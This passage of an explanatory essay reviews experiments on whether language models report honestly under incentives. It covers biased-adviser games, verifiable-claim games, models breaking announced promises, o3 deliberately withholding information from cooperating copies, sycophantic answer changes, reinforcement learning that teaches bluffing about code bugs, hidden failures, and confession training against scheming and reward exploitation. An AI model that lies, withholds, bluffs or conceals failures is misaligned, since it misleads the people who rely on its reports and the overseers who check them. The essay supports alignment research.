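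Either arrangement could remove doubt about whether the developer will pay once the work is done. If the money already belongs to an independent foundation, the developer saves nothing by changing its mind. A similar commitment would make the user's threat in the Confidence Game believable, because she could no longer forgive a confident failure when it suited her.

Legal enforcement alone wouldn't let the system tell whether the commitment exists. The developer could still save money by inventing the foundation and forging its documents, so the strategy-stealing objection would apply to the foundation instead of the payment. To answer that objection, the system would need evidence the developer can't fabricate.

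The trustees would also have to find out whether the system kept its promise. If it promised honest reports about flaws that never become apparent, they could be paying it for lies. Some promises to the system would be too large for anyone to keep. Redwood Research notes that a company couldn't compensate a system for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world, and doubts that any deal would do much to restrain a system in that position.

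## Do language models report as the theory predicts?

The theorems assume an agent that knows its payoff and sends whichever report maximizes it. For a language model, that assumption contains two claims. The first is that a payoff described in a prompt changes what the model reports. The second is that rewarding honest reports in training produces a model that later values honesty, even when nobody rewards it. Most experiments test the first claim by writing a game into a prompt. A few train small models on a chosen reward and measure how their reports change, which provides some evidence about the second claim but doesn't settle it.

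### A biased adviser

Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models the agent's role in Crawford and Sobel's model. Each prompt told the language model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, and asked for one short message. The researchers ran eight language models, from the older GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and collected 39,569 messages. They then trained software to predict the state from the messages, and used its predictions to measure how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The averages below leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in about 16% of its messages.

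| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information revealed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

More bias made the models' messages less informative, as the theory predicts, but the models still revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as they would in the most informative equilibrium. People in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than in equilibrium. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, whereas a biased agent in equilibrium becomes vague. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. A principal who knows the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the true number.

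A model would report this way if it expected the principal to take its number literally, because its payoff is highest when the principal's action equals the state plus its bias. An agent in Kartik's model with a lying cost of k = 1 would report the same way, even though it knows the principal will correct the number. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, though the first requires less reasoning.

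The reports therefore changed almost one for one with the bias stated in the prompt, but instructions about motives made a negligible difference. The researchers compared a neutral prompt with one that told the model to maximize its own payoff and one that stressed accurate and honest communication. Models added the bias to their reports even when the prompt stressed honesty.

Some of the models could find the equilibrium. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models almost never did. But most of the reasoning models may have applied a known formula to whatever number the prompt gave. When the prompt asked for two more intervals than any equilibrium permits, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly gave the true intervals instead, in 9% to 35%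 of its messages.

The models would also have done worse by playing the equilibrium. The software that stood in for the principal had already learned how each model writes, so it could correct an exaggerated number. With a bias of 0.12, an agent facing such a principal loses 0.0144 on average by revealing everything and about 0.05 by naming only one of the two equilibrium intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do if vague reports reduced their losses.

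An error in the original software also nearly reversed one of the paper's main conclusions. The software read the message "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it scored GPT-5.5's messages at 0.17 in a case where 80% of them used the exact equilibrium intervals. The corrected score was 0.54.

### Claims the principal can and cannot check

Most real reports combine claims that the principal can check with claims that it can't. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tests language models on such reports in a game called MixTalk. The agent describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car that has 12 or 24 attributes, half of them checkable. It may leave out any attribute, and each one it mentions slightly reduces its payoff. The principal, also a language model, can check a few attributes at some loss to its own payoff, and then estimates all of them. If a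 check contradicts what the agent said, the agent incurs a penalty.

Five models played both roles, with 90 games for each pairing. The table shows how they behaved as agents in the games with 12 attributes. Distortion is how far the claims were from the truth. Every measure in the table gives more weight to attributes that matter more to the agent.

| Model | Share of attributes left out | Distortion of checkable claims | Distortion of uncheckable claims | Average payoff |
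|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Kimi, Grok and GPT-5-mini distorted uncheckable claims more than checkable ones, as we would expect if penalties deter lies. The comparison is rough, because the two groups of attributes may not matter equally to the agent. GPT-4.1-mini hardly lied, yet it earned only 0.06 less than the best model on a scale from −1 to 1. Its honesty may reflect weak strategy more than a preference for the truth, since it was also by far the worst principal, with an average payoff of −0.20 against Gemini's 0.52. It judged the attributes about as accurately as Gemini did but spent three times as much on checks, so schemes based on inspection need a principal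 that inspects sensibly.

The researchers also varied what the principal could check, with Grok as the agent and GPT-5-mini as the principal. When the principal could check nothing, Grok invented and exaggerated much more. When the principal automatically learned the truth about every attribute Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavorable attributes instead. The theory predicts both changes, so this is good evidence that the chance of getting caught, as described in a prompt, can change a model's reports. But the experiment used only one pair of models, and the version without checks also made claims free, which may explain some of the extra lying.

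Models can also mislead others about their own plans. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) compares what models publicly announce in group games, such as how many fish they will catch, with what they then do. It finds that frontier models easily break these promises out of self-interest. Any difference between the announcement and the action counts as a lie, so a second model also rates how aware the first was of deceiving anyone. The researchers calculate how often each game offers a chance to gain by lying, because a model hasn't demonstrated honesty if it had nothing to gain by lying.

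### When helping costs nothing

An agent that gains nothing by lying or withholding information is indifferent, so its own payoff doesn't determine what it reports. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested eight models from 2025 in this position. Ten copies of a model each hold different information and need information from one another to complete tasks. A copy can answer a request with a true or false value, or ignore it, without reducing its own payoff. Only the recipient is penalized if it uses a false value in a task. Every copy is instructed in its prompt to cooperate and maximize the group's revenue. Each model played the 20-round game five times.

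Copies that always asked, shared and submitted promptly would complete about 204 tasks. Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% of that number, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%. To test whether the models were unwilling or unable to do better, the researchers had software send all the requests, so that the models mainly had to answer. Gemini-2.5-Pro then reached 99%, but o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini stayed below 20%. When software answered the requests instead, those three reached 92% to 95%, so they could do the rest of the work.

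Yadav and colleagues conclude that the three models deliberately withhold information. The private notes o3 wrote before acting support this, since 39% of them mention withholding or bargaining, compared with none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's. The case is weaker for o3-mini. In the ordinary game, it sent truthful replies equal to 95% of the requests it received, and its output fell by two thirds when software made the requests automatically. The large number of requests may have confused it.

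The researchers also made sharing strictly profitable by paying the sender $1,000 for each true piece of information, a tenth of the value of a task. o3's output nearly tripled, but only to about half of the maximum, and GPT-5-mini's rose by 75%. Spelling out the best policy (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit at once) helped seven of the eight models more than the bonus did. With these instructions and no bonus, GPT-5-mini's output doubled. A bonus in a prompt may therefore work partly because it indicates what the designer wants.

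### Pressure without a payoff

Models also change their reports when they have nothing to gain. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist and Update*, gave models evidence about a hidden fact and asked for an answer, which a user then disputed. In some versions, the prompt described the user as a reliable source, so a rational agent would take the disagreement as evidence, while in others the user merely insisted.

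Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, abandoned its answer in 77% of cases when the user merely insisted, while changes in style or in the user's prestige had no effect. It also switched nearly as often for a user whose statements were no more accurate than chance (54%) as for a reliable one (60%). *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that four other open models gave up correct answers under pressure 17% to 74% of the time, depending on the model.

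Training a model to resist pressure can also make it ignore evidence. Yang and Yeung fine-tuned the 7B model only to resist pressure. It then resisted pressure in every unfamiliar phrasing tested, but it accepted good evidence just 1% of the time, down from 88%. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in training on preferences between pairs of responses. Giving more weight to accepting corrections makes the model accept them from unreliable sources as well as reliable ones.

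Yang and Yeung got the model to both resist pressure and accept evidence by running it twice. They ran it on a copy of the prompt without the pressure, and transferred part of the model's internal activity from that run to the run with the original prompt. The model then passed essentially every test of both behaviors. But someone has to know which words in the prompt are pressure, and a version that needed only one run resisted pressure just 73% of the time.

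They call the original behavior a failure of incentive compatibility, which stretches the term, because the user offers the model nothing. The result is still a problem for mechanism design. If a model's report depends on things that don't affect its payoff, it may misreport even under a rule that makes honesty its best choice.

### A reward that pays for bluffing

A developer can also set the payoffs during training, where they change the model itself. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff. In one task, a model says whether a Python function is correct. The answer "correct" earns a reward of b without any check. The answer "buggy" earns r only if the model supplies an input on which the function fails.

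If the function is buggy, calling it "correct" is a bluff that always earns b, while an honest attempt earns r with probability p, the model's success rate. An agent that maximizes its expected payoff will be honest if pr exceeds b. For a model that succeeds 73.5% of the time, r must exceed about 1.36 times b.

The researchers tested this rule in seven settings, using two code models, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr above b ended with the model bluffing almost all the time. In six of the settings, they also found a lower ratio at which every run ended that way. The models had fewer than four billion parameters, so the threshold may not be as sharp in large ones.

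The rule treats the success rate as fixed, but training can raise it. On the logic puzzles, the researchers set pr at 95% of b and trained four copies of a model with the real check. They trained four more with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. The four copies trained with the real check ended up 68% to 85% honest, while all four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing. Practice made honest attempts succeed more often under the real check, but it couldn't improve the odds in the lottery. Under the real check, honesty therefore began to earn more reward than bluffing before the model had stopped answering honestly.

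Setting the reward for the honest verdict too high also backfired. With pr at three times b, the code models called about half of all correct functions buggy. An agent that knew the functions were correct would never do this, because no input makes a correct function fail, so calling it buggy earns nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute the error to spillover in training, where an update that makes "buggy" more likely for one function also makes it more likely for others. Uncertainty is another possible cause, since with these rewards a model that cannot tell whether a function is correct earns more on average by claiming a bug whenever the chance of one is above a third.

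One experiment comes closer to testing whether honesty lasts. The researchers first trained a model at a generous payoff, then cut the payoff so that pr, measured with the original success rate, was 92% of b. The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. When they trained the same model at the lower payoff from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and then recovered to at most 47%.

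Incentives could explain this apparently lasting habit, because the first stage had raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%. At the new rate, an honest attempt was worth about 1.07 times b, so honesty was still the better strategy. However, one other model stayed 83% honest after a cut made honesty worth 7% less than bluffing, although its success rate may have kept rising.

When the models bluffed on the easier logic puzzles, they still encoded the right answer. The researchers could read it from a model's internal activity even after its honesty had collapsed, using a simple statistical tool fitted before the training began.

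### When the reward ignores honesty

Many developers reward only the final result, so a model that has failed gets the same reward whether or not it admits the failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied how such a reward affects these admissions. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that usually admitted when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it 20 separate times, rewarding only correct solutions.

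The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate was 68% before training and 63% after, and half of the runs ended above the starting point. The reward didn't consistently teach the models to hide failures, but their honesty depended on chance. In the most extreme test, the researchers continued training ten times from the same saved midpoint, changing only the random numbers used afterward, and the admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

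Even rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic could change the outcome. The same happened with the harmless phrase "Thanks for the question", which appeared in 0% to 90% of responses when nothing in training determined when the model should say it. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Admission rates also varied widely in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, though smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi models showed less variation.

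Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalizing the model for drifting from its original behavior on failed answers. In 19 pairs of runs with the 7B model, the penalty cut the spread in admission rates by about two thirds, and the share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. The method preserves the model's existing behavior, so it wouldn't help with a model that was dishonest to begin with.

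### Rewarding confessions

Developers can instead reward the admission itself. But if admitting a failure lowers the reward for the task, the model has to weigh that loss against the reward for admitting it. Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI propose a way to avoid this conflict in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After the model answers, they ask it for a separate report on whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty, and nothing the model confesses changes the reward for its answer.

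The model then gains nothing by hiding a violation, so G is zero in the penalty condition dP ≥ G. Even a small penalty is enough if the judge flags false confessions more often than honest ones. The idea resembles Lovén and colleagues' proposal to reward a separate system only for accurate confidence, but here the model that did the work also makes the confession.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior, such as inventing facts, ignoring instructions, scheming and exploiting flaws in a reward. On average, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess was higher. The training made confessions only modestly more honest, because the model already often confessed when asked.

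The method works only if honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A judge that misses a violation, like the evaluators who see only part of what happened, may reward a report that says there was none. The developer also has to keep the two rewards separate. If it used confessions to find and penalize bad answers, the model would again have an incentive to hide violations. Even with separate rewards, the same network writes the answer and the confession, so training on one could affect the other, as it did between functions in Bottman and Oblomkov's code models.

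A model that confesses reliably may still not value honesty. Its training rewarded honesty in the confession and did not change its incentives when answering. A developer could use the confessions to catch bad answers without assuming that the model will volunteer the truth elsewhere.

Feng and colleagues found another limit when they rewarded admissions directly on programming tasks. The reward made admissions more common, or restored them after a decline, as long as the model still made them occasionally. Once the model stopped making them, the reward had nothing to reinforce. A developer who wants to reward admissions therefore has to start before other training eliminates them.
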